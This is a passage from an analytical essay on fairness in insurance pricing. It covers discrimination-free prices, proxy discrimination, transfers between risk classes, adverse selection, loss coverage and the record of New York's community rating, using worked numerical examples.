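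Other features of the method are more attractive. Riskier groups never pay less than safer ones in the same class, and no premium falls outside the range of the class's expected losses. An insurer could also use one model across the United States and apply a different α in each state. But the insurer needs to know each customer's sensitive trait, and unless α is 1, it can end up charging customers different prices because of that trait. After *Test-Achats*, a European insurer couldn't price by sex in this way.

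Zhang and colleagues suggest plotting the model's error against α to help choose its value. In one simulation, where random noise alone contributes about 1,600 to the squared error, the error rises from 1,659 with almost no constraint to 1,697 at α = 0.4 and 12,798 at α = 0.99. In an American health insurance dataset with sex as the sensitive trait, it stays at 10.41 up to α = 0.6 and reaches only 10.70 at 0.8. They conclude that a higher α is easier to defend for the health data. However, the error probably stays flat there because men's and women's predicted costs were already close enough to satisfy the rule, so a high α changes the predictions little. The plot shows how much accuracy is lost at each α, but people still have to decide how much they are willing to give up for solidarity.

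### Classes, averages and transfers

*Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing* (Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich, 2026) divides pricing into three steps. The insurer sorts customers into classes, calculates an average risk price for each class, and then adds a surcharge or rebate. These transfers must sum to zero over a chosen population. Separating the steps makes it easier to see whether a group's disadvantage comes from the classes or the transfers.

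One motor insurance example has eight levels of expected loss, from 88 to 116, and three protected groups of equal size. The groups' average expected losses are 98.00, 100.76 and 105.72. If each level has its own class, everyone can pay their expected loss. But the classes then contain different mixes of the three groups, so knowing a customer's class gives some information about their group. An insurer can reduce this information by merging neighbouring levels, but this makes prices less accurate.

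| Number of classes | Difference in group mix between classes | Mean squared gap between price and expected loss | The same gap after transfers that cancel group effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.116 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.107 | 3.97 | 4.20 |
| 3 | 0.094 | 8.43 | 9.90 |
| 2 | 0.067 | 19.05 | not possible |

Hansen and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable whenever expected loss is related to group membership. Write Γ for the difference in group mix between classes, Γ₀ for its smallest value under perfectly accurate prices, and δ for the smallest gap between two levels of expected loss. If the insurer's customers resemble the population that the regulator cares about, then

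mean squared gap ≥ (δ²/4) × (Γ₀ − Γ).

For the scheme with two classes, the formula guarantees a gap of only about 0.2, while the actual gap is 19.05. The theorem shows that less revealing classes create a gap, but it may be a poor guide to how large the gap is.

Accurate predictions also show which classes can be merged with the smallest increase in the mean squared gap between price and expected loss. Merging classes a and b, which contain shares qₐ and q_b of the customers, increases this gap by qₐq_b/(qₐ + q_b) times the squared difference between their average expected losses. For two classes with a tenth of the customers each, the increase is 5 if their averages are 500 and 510, but 500 if they are 500 and 600. The best classes to merge have similar average expected losses and very different group mixes.

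Merging classes also creates cross-subsidies between groups. With two classes, the lowest-cost group pays 1.07 too much on average, and the highest-cost group pays 1.12 too little. Transfers between classes can sometimes cancel these cross-subsidies. With four classes, this adds only 0.23 to the mean squared gap, but with two it is impossible because two prices can't satisfy the conditions for all three groups.

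Even where such a correction is possible, it can produce absurd prices. Suppose everyone in group 1 has an expected loss of 90 and everyone in group 2 has an expected loss of 110. The insurer has two equally large classes, one with 60 percent of group 1 and 40 percent of group 2, and the other the reverse. To make each group pay the right amount on average, it must charge 50 in the first class and 150 in the second. Group 1 then pays 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 150 = 90 on average, and group 2 pays 110, but every individual pays at least 40 more or less than their expected loss. The more evenly the classes mix the groups, the more extreme the prices become.

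An auditor who checked only the mix of groups in each class wouldn't notice this. Hansen and colleagues construct classifications that have the same Γ but for which the cost of correcting the groups' averages grows without limit. Regulators who care about what groups pay therefore need to look at premiums as well as classes.

When transfers can't cancel every group's effect, someone must choose which imbalance to accept. In the scheme with two classes, minimising the spread between the groups leaves average effects of 0.141, −0.205 and 0.065, where a positive number is an overcharge. Minimising the largest overcharge instead leaves 0.107, −0.215 and 0.107, which protects the group that does worst but increases the spread.

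Boonen, Fan and Quan (2026) faced the same kind of choice in *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing*. They tested several pricing methods on two sets of French motor policies, one with 100,000 records and one with 17,001, and scored them on accuracy and three kinds of fairness. The method that best equalised men's and women's average premiums did poorly at treating similar individuals alike. They then used a search algorithm to combine the methods and find prices that couldn't improve on one criterion without getting worse on another. To choose among these, they applied a rule that favours solutions close to an ideal score on every criterion. This rule produces a balanced compromise, but a legislature might have good reasons to want an unbalanced one.

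### Keeping the transfer in place

In these pricing frameworks, Boonen and colleagues leave out competition, and Hansen and colleagues leave changes in policyholders' behaviour to future work. This is a serious gap because competition can undo a voluntary transfer just as it undoes a single rate. If one insurer charges 561 and 449 under the α rule, a rival can win its low-risk customers by offering them 420.

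Making the rule compulsory for all insurers solves only part of the problem. With α at 0.8, the rival can obey the law by charging low-risk customers 420 and high-risk customers 525. It earns 20 on each low-risk customer and loses 75 on each high-risk one, so it makes a profit as long as fewer than about one in five of its customers are high-risk. It therefore has a strong reason to keep high-risk people away, and its accurate model helps identify them.

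An insurer banned from using that model's score in its premiums can still use it to decide who sees its advertisements or, where the law allows, whose applications it rejects. Geruso and colleagues wrote in their 2017 slides that "price is just one screen". Disclosure would help only if regulators could examine marketing, benefits and refusals as well as the pricing model.

Equalisation goes further because it removes insurers' motive to undercut each other for low-risk customers. At the balanced prices of 556 and 444, a fund could collect 44 from insurers for every low-risk customer and pay them 44 for every high-risk one. A rival charging low-risk customers 420 would then lose 24 on each. Low-risk customers could still decline to buy at 444, so the arrangement may also need subsidies or a duty to insure.

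The fund must also predict about as well as the insurers do. Suppose it predicts a cost of 4,000 for each person in a group, but an insurer with better data can divide them into those who will cost 3,500 on average and those who will cost 4,500. The insurer can make an average of 500 on each person in the first group and has a reason to avoid the second. Whenever insurers get better at predicting costs, they can sort people this way until the fund catches up. To keep the price separate from the prediction, the public body that sets the transfer may therefore need the same data about people's health and habits as the companies it regulates.

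## Whether removing a trait from a model removes its effect

The choice between barring a trait and correcting the price afterwards depends on what happens when an insurer deletes the trait from its data. This is partly a statistical question, and a small example is enough to answer it.

### What a model estimates without the trait

A hypothetical car insurer has equal numbers of male and female customers. The men cost it an average of 600 a year and the women 400, whatever size of car they drive. Men own 80 percent of the large cars and 20 percent of the small ones. If its model included both sex and car size, the insurer would charge every man 600 and every woman 400, and car size would not affect the price.

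Then a new law forbids pricing by sex, and the insurer deletes that column from its data. A model that minimises squared error now predicts the average loss of people with the same size of car. For large cars this is 0.8 × 600 + 0.2 × 400 = 560, and for small cars it is 440. The "blind" model's price is 120 higher for a large car, although car size has no effect on claims.

The same thing happens in any model of this kind. Write Y for the loss, X for the characteristics that insurers may use and D for the protected trait. Then

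E[Y | X] = Σ_d E[Y | X, D = d] × P(D = d | X).

The first factor is the average cost of people in group d who have characteristics X. The second is the share of people with characteristics X who belong to group d. In the example, the first factor is the same for both sizes of car, so the whole difference between 560 and 440 comes from the second. Pricing by car size here is proxy discrimination, which means pricing by a permitted variable that predicts loss partly or wholly because it stands in for a protected trait.

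The ban still reduces the gap between what men and women pay on average from 200 to 72, with men now paying 536 and women 464. But a woman with a large car pays 560, which is 160 more than women cost the insurer, because most large-car owners are men.

*Discrimination-free insurance pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) gives native language as a realistic example. If only members of one ethnic group speak a language, it may have little bearing on claims but still predict ethnicity very well. According to *What is fair?* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2024), a blind price is affected only if two conditions hold. The permitted variables must carry information about the trait, and expected loss must still depend on the trait among people who are alike in those variables. Suppose, as in the earlier mileage example, that men cost 600 only because they drive 15,000 kilometres a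 year while women drive 10,000. If the insurer records mileage, the second condition fails. The blind model then charges by the kilometre, and car size no longer affects the price.

### The discrimination-free price

The remedy that Lindholm and colleagues proposed in 2022 is to keep the first factor in the formula and replace the second. The insurer estimates the cost of every combination of X and D, then averages over D with weights that are the same for all customers:

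h(X) = Σ_d E[Y | X, D = d] × P*(D = d).

The natural weights P* are each group's share of all the insurer's customers. In the example each share is one half, so the discrimination-free price is 500 for both sizes of car.

The formula is more useful when the permitted variable also has an effect of its own. Suppose now that a large car adds 100 to expected claims whoever drives it.

| | Small car | Large car | Difference |
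|---|---|---|---|
| Men's expected loss | 600 | 700 | 100 |
| Women's expected loss | 400 | 500 | 100 |
| Blind price | 440 | 660 | 220 |
| Discrimination-free price | 500 | 600 | 100 |

The blind price more than doubles the effect of the car. Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu (2026), in *Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination*, show how to split such a price difference into two parts. The small car's price is 440. If the car changes but the mix of men and women stays the same as among small-car owners, the average cost is 0.2 × 700 + 0.8 × 500 = 540. That rise of 100 is the direct effect. Switching to the mix among large-car owners raises the price to 660, and this further rise of 120 is the proxy effect.

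Proxying can also hide a real risk. If women owned 80 percent of the large cars, the blind price would be 540 for a large car and 560 for a small one, so drivers would pay less to insure the car that causes more claims. The discrimination-free prices would still be 600 for a large car and 500 for a small one.

Under certain assumptions, the discrimination-free price can be read causally, as the average claim if drivers were assigned large or small cars regardless of their sex. Lindholm and colleagues don't rely on this reading, because insurers never observe everything that matters, such as a driver's state of mind. The remaining surcharge of 100 might reflect something unrecorded, perhaps a taste for speed. The formula stops car size from standing in for sex, but not for other hidden variables.

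### What the correction costs

An insurer can quote a discrimination-free price without asking a new customer's sex, but it needs to know the sex of past customers to estimate the 600 and the 400. So a rule that stops insurers from recording a trait also stops them from removing its indirect effect. Partial records may be enough, though. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) deals with portfolios where only some policies record the trait. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) addresses privacy more directly. One familiar way to protect a sensitive answer is to have customers reply at random a known fraction of the time. The insurer then can't be sure that any one person's answer is true, but it can still correct the averages for the random replies.

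Sometimes the necessary data can't exist. Lindholm and colleagues imagine an insurer that records education and has "girls college degree" as a category. No man has that degree, so nobody can observe what a man with it would cost to insure. If there is also a boys' college, no choice of weights solves the problem, and the insurer has to drop the variable or rely on an assumption it can't check.

Discrimination-free prices may also fail to cover claims. The 2022 paper illustrates this with an invented health insurance portfolio:

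| | Women | Men | Blind rate | Discrimination-free rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 32 claims in 133 policy-years | 4 in 24 | 0.229 | 0.200 |
| Non-smokers | 28 in 131 | 48 in 301 | 0.176 | 0.184 |

There were 112 claims, but the discrimination-free rates predict only 110.77. The shortfall arises because the difference between the sexes is wider among smokers, most of whom are women, and the formula gives women less weight in that group than their actual share. In the car example the difference is 200 for both sizes of car, so there is no shortfall. The insurer can make up the shortfall by adding a flat amount to every premium, by raising all premiums by about 1.1 percent, or by giving women a weight of 48.3 percent instead of their actual share of 44.8 percent. These options distribute the cost differently, and no mathematical rule determines which to use.

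Removing a trait also makes prices less accurate. In an example from the 2024 paper, women aged 20 to 40 have extra health costs because of pregnancy, men have lower costs in general, and the female customers are younger on average. With sex in the model, the mean squared error is 100, all of it due to chance. Leaving sex out raises it to about 197, and the discrimination-free price raises it to about 218. Most of the increase comes from no longer pricing by sex, and removing the proxy effect adds comparatively little.

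### Proxy discrimination and unequal averages

When a large car really adds 100 to claims, men still pay more on average than women at discrimination-free prices, 580 against 520, because they own more large cars. These prices will not satisfy someone who thinks fairness requires men and women to pay the same on average.

Lindholm and colleagues (2024) argue that this is a separate complaint. Proxy discrimination concerns how an insurer arrives at a price, while demographic disparity concerns what different groups pay. They define proxy discrimination by comparing two insurers with the same expected loss for every type of customer, the same numbers of men and women, and the same numbers of large and small cars. The insurers differ only in who owns which car. A pricing method that avoids proxy discrimination must produce the same prices at both, but the blind method charges 660 and 440 where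 men own most of the large cars, and 600 and 500 where men and women own them equally. A customer can therefore pay 60 more for the same car because of who else is insured.

Lindholm and colleagues prove that neither property guarantees the other. An example with different costs shows both failures. Suppose that women cost 500 with a small car and 560 with a large one, that men cost 400 and 460, and that men again own 80 percent of the large cars. The blind price is 480 for everyone, so men and women pay the same. This happens only because the model uses car size as a proxy for sex, which lowers the price for a large car by enough to cancel its extra cost of 60. The discrimination-free prices are 510 for a large car and 450 for a small one. Removing the proxy effect therefore creates a disparity in which men pay 498 on average and women 462, although men cost less.

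An insurer could equalise average premiums directly. In the earlier case, where men pay an average of 580 and women 520, it could take 30 off every man's premium and add 30 to every woman's. But a woman would then pay 60 more than a man with the same car, which is open discrimination by sex. The 2024 paper finds a similar problem with more sophisticated methods that equalise the entire distribution of prices, because the adjustments depend on each customer's protected trait. They also depend on the insurer's mix of customers, so two companies would have to treat the same characteristic differently.

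### Measuring the two effects

Since an insurer usually can't remove both effects, it helps to know how large each one is. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, give a measure for each. Demographic unfairness is the share of the variation in prices that lies between protected groups. Proxy discrimination is the share that no fixed mixture of the groups' own prices can reproduce. If π(X) is the price and μ(X, d) is the expected loss of someone in group d with characteristics X, it equals

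min E[(π(X) − c − Σ_d v_d μ(X, d))²] / Var(π(X)).

The minimum is taken over a constant c and weights v_d, all of which are the same for every customer. The weights are non-negative and sum to at most 1. An auditor with a good estimate of μ can apply this measure to any set of prices without knowing how the insurer produced them.

The blind prices of 660 and 440 differ by 220, and the closest acceptable prices differ by 100, so the proxy score is (120/220)², or about 0.30. The demographic score is 0.36. At the discrimination-free prices, the proxy score falls to zero but the demographic score is still 0.36, even though the gap between men's and women's average premiums has shrunk from 132 to 60. The demographic score doesn't change because it measures a share of the variation in prices, and all the prices are now closer together. A regulator concerned with how much more men or women pay would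 need to look at the gap itself.

The proxy score can also miss proxies that hide a real difference in risk, although it detects those that exaggerate one. Any flat price scores zero, meaning no proxy discrimination, and this includes the uniform price of 480, which fails the 2024 test.

Lindholm and colleagues applied the measures to a real motor portfolio from around the turn of the century, with 165,511 policy-years and 41,608 claims. The insurer recorded customers' ethnicity to monitor who was buying insurance, but didn't use it for pricing. One of the five ethnic groups had about 36 claims per 100 policy-years, while the others had between 23 and 26.

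| Price | Demographic unfairness | Proxy discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Using ethnicity | 0.0892 | 0.00924 |
| Blind | 0.0639 | 0.00277 |
| Discrimination-free | 0.0533 | 0 |

Leaving ethnicity out removed less than a third of the demographic score, and also removing the proxy effect reduced it only slightly more. Most of the remaining disparity came from differences in other risk factors. The proxy score for the blind price is tiny partly because it is a ratio of variances. Its square root is about 0.05, so a typical customer's price was off by about 5 percent of the standard deviation of prices.

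Proxy discrimination was strongest for the ethnic group with the highest claim rate, and within that group for drivers aged about 20. The variable that contributed most took the same value for 61 percent of this ethnic group and for 82 to 86 percent of the others. The researchers withheld its name for commercial reasons. An auditor who looked only at the average for the whole portfolio could easily have dismissed the problem.

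Miao and Pesenti (2026), in *Discrimination-Insensitive Pricing*, instead call a premium free of discrimination if a slight shift in the distribution of the protected trait would not change it. The insurer fits its loss model with all the data, then makes the smallest change to the probabilities used for pricing that removes the premium's sensitivity to such a shift. With several protected traits there may be no solution, in which case the insurer solves the problem for each trait separately and combines the answers.

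Miao and Pesenti also require the expected loss to stay the same, so that premiums cover claims and no cross-subsidies arise. This seems to hold for every set of permitted characteristics. If it does, a premium equal to the expected loss stays at the blind price, and the owner of a large car would still pay 660. The method therefore matters mainly for premiums that include a margin for risk, the broader class they study. The method is also less natural for a trait like sex, which can't change by a small amount, so they replace the categories with a smoothed numerical variable.

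### Why more data creates more proxies

The legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz (2020) argued in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* that machine learning makes the problem much worse. They define proxy discrimination as a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected class and is useful to the firm at least partly for that reason. Prince (2020) gave two examples in *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides for American insurance legislators. Facebook "likes" might predict mortality because they correlate with race, and shopping at a men's clothing store might predict car claims because it correlates with sex.

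Firms once had to use proxies for a forbidden trait deliberately, for instance by choosing a postcode because of who lived there. Prince and Schwarcz pointed out that intent is no longer necessary. If a forbidden trait predicts losses and no other variable in the data captures why, a model trained for accuracy will give weight to whatever correlates with the trait, and the insurer may know only that the model predicts well.

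The mathematics supports them. The blind price is closer, in mean squared error, to the price that uses the forbidden trait than any other price based on permitted variables. TheGAP shrinks as those variables reveal more about the trait. In the earlier example, men cost 600, women cost 400 and the car has no effect. An insurer there might never record sex but have ten variables, each as good a guide to sex as car size and unrelated to one another among people of the same sex. Its blind model would then charge men about 595 on average and women about 405, which is close to the sex-based pricing the law forbids.

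Deleting car size, the most obvious proxy, hardly helps, because the other nine variables still produce average prices of about 594 and 406. Even if a regulator deleted nine of the ten variables, a gap of 72 could remain. Prince and Schwarcz add that if a firm withholds the most intuitive proxies, the model will use less intuitive ones, which are presumably harder for a regulator to recognise.

Removing a variable can even strengthen the proxy effect. A regulator might ban mileage because it is correlated with sex. But if mileage explains why men cost more to insure, a model without it will use variables such as car size and shopping habits as proxies for sex. Two variables in the study of the motor portfolio seemed to limit the proxy effect in this way, since their contributions were negative when the researchers divided the total effect among the variables.

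The argument therefore doesn't apply to all new data. Data on how people drive can reduce proxy discrimination if it captures the causes of accidents, while data on what they buy will probably increase it. The measured effects are also smaller than the theory might suggest. Abootalebi and colleagues found weak but systematic proxy effects for sex in two insurance datasets. In one, a public set of motor policies, age was the only clear predictor of sex, and each extra year lowered the odds that a driver was a woman by about 1 percent. But the study used ordinary rating factors, and Prince and Schwarcz were worried about models with far more information.

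Prince and Schwarcz propose allowing insurers to discriminate only on approved grounds, which avoids having to deal with proxies one at a time. They also suggest making firms collect and disclose data on membership of protected classes, and requiring statistical models that isolate the predictive power of the permitted variables. The discrimination-free price is one way to do the last of these.

### Do credit scores stand in for income?

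An ordinary regression can show whether a given variable is acting as a proxy. The analyst fits a model of claims without the protected trait, adds the trait, and checks whether the variable's coefficient changes. In the car example, the coefficient on a large car falls from 220 to 100 when sex is added, so 120 of it was due to sex. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) describes this as a test for omitted-variable bias and finds the same logic in a draft Colorado regulation and in a 2007 US Federal Trade Commission study of credit-based insurance scores. A simpler test measures how well the permitted variables predict the trait, but it shows only that they could act as proxies, because the trait might have no effect on claims.

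Credit-based insurance scores summarise a customer's borrowing and repayment record. Critics have long suspected that the scores predict claims because they stand in for income. Darcy Steeg Morris, Daniel Schwarcz and Joshua Teitelbaum tested this in *Do Credit-Based Insurance Scores Proxy for Income in Predicting Auto Claim Risk?* (2017). They noted that earlier studies had measured income only by area, which reveals little about differences between neighbours. Their data covered households that had bought both car and home insurance from one American company, so they could measure income by the insured value of the home as well as by the median income of the census tract. They found that the scores were not a proxy for income in a standard model of car insurance claims.

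This is good evidence against the simplest version of the suspicion. But house value is an imperfect measure of income, since a retired couple can have an expensive house and a small income, and adding a trait measured with error to the model removes only part of any proxy effect. The sample also left out people with no home to insure, who include many of the poorest drivers. And the finding concerns proxy discrimination, not demographic disparity. If people with low incomes tend to have worse scores, they will pay more on average even if the scores predict claims for reasons unrelated to income.

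### Proxies that also cause losses

The hardest variables to handle are those that affect risk directly and also act as proxies for a protected trait, like the large car that adds 100 to claims and 220 to the blind price. Lindholm and colleagues give the example of diabetes, which raises medical costs directly but is also more common in some ethnic groups than in others. Removing it from a health insurer's model would discard real information about risk, but keeping it could let it act as a proxy for ethnicity. The four positions in the dispute imply different answers about how to treat such variables.

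A defender of actuarial fairness should want the insurer to use sex openly, and charge 700, 600, 500 or 400. If the law forbids that, they have a reason to prefer the blind prices, which match the average cost of each car's owners. The discrimination-free prices overcharge small-car owners by 60, so a competitor could profitably offer them cover at 460. However, someone who swaps a large car for a small one saves the pool only 100 but pays 220 less under the blind prices. A defender who cares mainly about encouraging people to reduce their risks therefore has a reason to prefer the discrimination-free prices.

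Advocates of risk solidarity care less about whether a variable is a proxy than about whether people should bear the cost it predicts. Few would ask other drivers to pay the extra cost of insuring someone's large car. But under the discrimination-free price, people with diabetes still pay for the direct cost of their illness, and anyone who accepts Daniels's argument from need will reject that charge even if it has nothing to do with ethnicity.

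The discrimination-free price fits best with the view that insurers should ignore certain traits but may otherwise price by risk. It keeps the 100 that the car adds and removes the 120 that comes from its owners' sex. Whether that is enough depends on why the trait deserves protection. If an ethnic group has more diabetes because of past discrimination, pricing the direct effect of the disease also carries that injustice into the premium. Someone who objects to compounding injustice would have to go further than the formula does.

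Those who would predict first and correct afterwards should want the insurer to estimate all four costs and state the transfers that result. At full expected cost, men would pay 680 on average and women 420. Under the blind prices, women pay on average 64 more than their expected cost and men 64 less. Under the discrimination-free prices the difference is 100, so removing the proxy effect increases the cross-subsidy from women to men. On this view, a legislature may decide that the larger transfer is right, but it should choose the amount itself rather than leave it to a formula. Calculating either transfer requires data on the protected trait, and insurers' records of ethnicity are often incomplete.

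## Whether pools survive when insurers may not price by health

A law can stop a health insurer from charging people more because they have diabetes, but keeping people without diabetes in the same pool is harder. If enough of them leave, those who remain will pay the higher price anyway. Critics of such laws, known as community rating, call this a death spiral. Some American industry groups predicted one when several states adopted community rating in the 1990s, and economists now have three decades of evidence to test that prediction.

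### How a pool unravels

Suppose half of an insurer's customers have expected losses of 5,000 a year and half have 3,000. Each would pay up to 25 percent more than their own expected loss to be insured, so a high-risk customer would pay at most 6,250 and a low-risk customer 3,750. If insurers may price by health and have no running costs, they charge 5,000 and 3,000, and everyone buys. If the law requires a single price, the insurer needs 4,000 per customer to break even. That is 250 more than low-risk customers will pay, so they leave. The price then rises to 5,000, because the remaining customers are all high-risk.

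The law then helps nobody. High-risk customers pay 5,000, as they would without it, and low-risk customers go without cover that they value at 3,750 and would cost 3,000 to provide.

Write L and H for the low and high expected losses, q for the share of customers who are high-risk, and k for the extra fraction that people will pay for certainty. The common price is L + q(H − L), and a low-risk customer will pay at most (1 + k)L. Low-risk customers therefore stay if

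q(H − L) ≤ kL.

The left side is the cross-subsidy each of them pays (1,000 in the example), and the right side is what certainty is worth to them (750).

Fairly small changes would save this pool. If the low-risk customers had expected losses of 3,500, they would stay because certainty would be worth 875 to them and the cross-subsidy would be only 750. This is why Pantin's Charles and David both stay insured at one price. The pool would also hold if people were cautious enough to pay a third more than their expected loss, or if only three customers in ten were high-risk.

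A government can get the same result with a subsidy or a fine. A subsidy of 250 for each low-risk customer makes cover at 4,000 just worth buying, and because these customers stay, each high-risk customer pays 1,000 less. Low-risk customers are hard to identify, but age is a rough guide. Siegelman (2024), in *Risky Business*, a review essay on the economics of selection, cites a study which found that a subsidy only for the young would lower premiums for everyone, since young people are cheap to insure and quick to drop cover when prices rise. A fine of 250 for going uninsured would also keep low-risk customers in, but they would pay 250 more for cover than it is worth to them.

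With more than two kinds of customer, the spiral can stop partway. If a third group of the same size has expected losses of 4,000, the common price is still 4,000 and the 3,000 group still leaves, which raises the price to 4,500. But the middle group will pay up to 5,000, so it stays, and the pool survives with two-thirds of its members.

Some people who find full cover too expensive will buy a policy that covers less instead of going without, and this shift is easily mistaken for a market collapse. In *Did Community Rating Induce an Adverse Selection Death Spiral?*, Buchmueller and DiNardo (2002) point out that an insurer with a comprehensive plan may lose its young members and see its costs rise while the number of insured people in the market stays the same. Researchers studying community rating therefore have to distinguish between a market that collapses, one that shrinks, and one in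 which healthy people move to plans that cover less.

### What the theory adds

Rothschild and Stiglitz explained in 1976 how policies with limited cover can keep an insurance market going when insurers can't tell high-risk customers from low-risk ones, or aren't allowed to act on the difference. As Siegelman describes their model, insurers offer full cover at a high price and a cheaper policy with a large deductible, the part of a loss that the customer pays. The deductible deters high-risk people, who expect to pay it more often.

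The earlier example of a medical test, in which people with an income of 12,000 had either a 10 or a 30 percent chance of losing 10,000, shows how large the deductible may have to be. Insurers can sell full cover for 3,000 and a thin policy for about 320 that pays only about 3,200 of the loss. High-risk people then have no reason to switch to the thin policy, while low-risk people prefer it both to full cover and to no cover. If it paid out any more at the same rate, high-risk people would buy it too and insurers would lose money on it. Everyone has some insurance, but low-risk people bear two thirds of their loss themselves and contribute nothing to the cost of anyone else's. A ban on pricing by health can therefore fail to produce any risk solidarity even though nobody drops out. (The model depends heavily on its assumptions about competition, and some rival models do allow a cross-subsidy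 to survive.)

Keith Crocker and Arthur Snow used a similar framework in 1986 to study bans on traits that predict risk imperfectly, such as sex. They showed that if insurers can observe the trait at no cost, the people who gain from its use could compensate those who lose and still be better off. A government could arrange this by letting insurers classify customers and then taxing some policies to subsidise others. This supports predicting risk accurately and correcting the price afterwards. But without the compensation, people in the higher-risk class may be worse off than under a ban.

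Liran Einav and Amy Finkelstein made the harm from selection easier to measure. Researchers who can observe how many people buy at different prices, and what those people claim, can estimate how much worthwhile cover goes unsold. An insurer's costs, unlike those of most sellers, depend on who buys. In the example with limits of 6,250 and 3,750, an insurer charging 6,000 attracts only people who cost 5,000, and has to lower its price to 3,750 before it attracts anyone who costs 3,000. For each low-risk person who leaves, the unsold cover would have been worth 750 more than it cost.

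Estimates of this kind matter because selection is sometimes weak. Siegelman cites French car insurance, where a well-known study found no sign of it, and American credit life insurance, which insurers sell without asking about the buyer's health. Selection can also run in the opposite direction, when careful people are both more eager to buy insurance and cheaper to cover. In *Some Novel Perspectives on Risk Classification*, Thomas reviews the empirical studies and also concludes that adverse selection is often hard to observe.

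Letting insurers price by health doesn't get rid of selection either. The economist Nathan Hendren applied insurers' underwriting manuals to people in a large health survey and found that nearly 20 percent would have been refused life insurance and 30 percent long-term care insurance. As Siegelman explains, people with a serious diagnosis often know things about their prospects that aren't in any medical record, so a higher price would attract mainly those who expect to cost even more. Insurers therefore refuse the whole group. The realistic alternative to a common price is a market where many sick people can't buy cover at any price.

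### Fewer people insured, more losses covered

Most writers on adverse selection count the people insured. The actuarial researcher Guy Thomas has argued for using loss coverage instead, meaning the expected losses that insurance compensates, because people at higher risk need cover more. In *Loss Coverage in Insurance Markets*, Hao, Tapadar and Thomas (2015) imagine 1,000 people, of whom 800 have a 1 percent chance of a loss and 200 have a 4 percent chance, which makes 16 expected losses a year. When insurers charge by risk, half of each group buys insurance. The table shows what might happen under a single price, assuming each loss is 100,000.

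| | Risk-based prices | One price, moderate selection | One price, severe selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 1,000 or 4,000 | 2,000 | 2,154 |
| Low-risk buyers | 400 | 300 | 200 |
| High-risk buyers | 100 | 150 | 125 |
| People insured | 500 | 450 | 325 |
| Losses covered | 8 | 9 | 7 |

With moderate selection, insurance pays for 9 losses instead of 8, even though the average price rises and the number of customers falls, which is usually taken as proof of harm. If the single price attracted 175 high-risk buyers instead of 150, the pool would cover 10 losses with 475 members.

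Whether loss coverage rises or falls depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1 percent. If the elasticity is exactly 1, each group spends the same total amount on insurance whatever the price. Insurers' income then doesn't change, and since they break even, neither do the losses they pay for. Applying the formulas that Hao and colleagues derive to the same population gives these results for a single price:

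| Elasticity in both groups | Price | People insured | Losses covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 424 | 8.5 |
| 1 | 2,500 | 320 | 8 |
| 2 | 3,400 | 173 | 5.9 |

At even higher elasticities, nearly all the low-risk people leave, the price approaches 4,000, and the pool covers only 4 losses. *Demand Elasticity, Risk Classification and Loss Coverage*, an earlier article by Thomas, describes this as a collapse in loss coverage.

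The possible gain is smaller than the possible harm. If everyone has the same elasticity and the high risk is r times the low one, a single price can multiply loss coverage by at most

½(r^¼ + r^−¼).

For risks of 1 and 4 percent this is 1.06, a gain of 6 percent, whereas very sensitive demand would cut loss coverage in half. Reaching 9 or 10 losses requires high-risk people to respond more strongly to the lower price than low-risk people do to the higher one. The opposite happens in the severe case in the first table, where loss coverage falls even though the elasticity of low-risk demand is about 0.9, below 1, because the elasticity of high-risk demand is less than 0.4.

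In *Insurance Loss Coverage and Demand Elasticities* (2016), Hao, Macdonald and colleagues give two conditions that together guarantee at least as much loss coverage under a single price as under risk-based prices. Demand elasticity must be below 1 for every group whose price rises, and at least as high for every group whose price falls as for those whose price rises. The first condition looks realistic, since the estimates they collected were between 0 and 0.2 for American health insurance, 0.35 to 0.5 for Australian health insurance and 0.71 to 0.92 for American whole life insurance. They know of no evidence on whether high-risk people respond more strongly to price, but consider it plausible because insurance takes up more of those people's budgets.

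An economist who measures benefits by what people will pay would object even to the favourable case. The 50 extra high-risk buyers had turned down cover at 4,000, so they value it at less than the 4,000 it costs to provide. The 100 low-risk people who leave had been willing to pay at least the 1,000 their cover costs. By this measure the single price is inefficient for both groups, even though it covers more losses.

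*Why insurance works better with some adverse selection*, a University of Kent article setting out Thomas's position, replies that willingness to pay reflects inattention and mistakes, whereas anyone can count the losses that insurers pay. A stronger reply in health insurance is that some people turn down cover at 4,000 because they don't have 4,000. But loss coverage takes no account of what anyone pays, so it would always be highest if the law forced everyone to insure, however much some people disliked the price. In *Insurance Loss Coverage and Social Welfare*, Hao, Macdonald and colleagues connect loss coverage to the sum of people's expected well-being, but they assume that premiums are negligible, and health premiums seldom are.

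### Community rating in the 1990s

New York passed the strictest of the American laws. From April 1993 insurers had to accept every small firm and individual who applied, and could vary the price of a plan only by region, family type and whether the buyer was a firm or an individual. Officials said they mainly wanted to help the state's non-profit Blue Cross and Blue Shield plans, which already sold cover on similar terms and complained of losing healthy customers to less scrupulous rivals. Premiums then rose by at least 20 percent for two in five people with individual policies, and one insurer raised its rates for single men under 30 by 170 percent.

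Buchmueller and DiNardo looked for a death spiral by comparing New York with Pennsylvania, which passed no reform, and Connecticut, which still let premiums for small firms vary by age and sex. They used a government household survey covering 1987 to 1996. For each state they compared the change in coverage among self-employed people and workers in small firms with the change among workers in large firms, which the law didn't affect.

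Coverage in New York's small firms fell, and the people who stayed insured were older, but almost the same thing happened in the other two states. The law's estimated effect for 1991 to 1996 was close to zero, with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, so a rise or fall of nearly 3 points is possible. Over the full ten years, the estimate was a fall of 1.6 points, which was not quite statistically significant. Buchmueller and DiNardo preferred the shorter period because New York had begun to fall behind Pennsylvania well before the reform. They also found no sign that workers under 40 lost coverage faster than older ones, as they would have in a death spiral.

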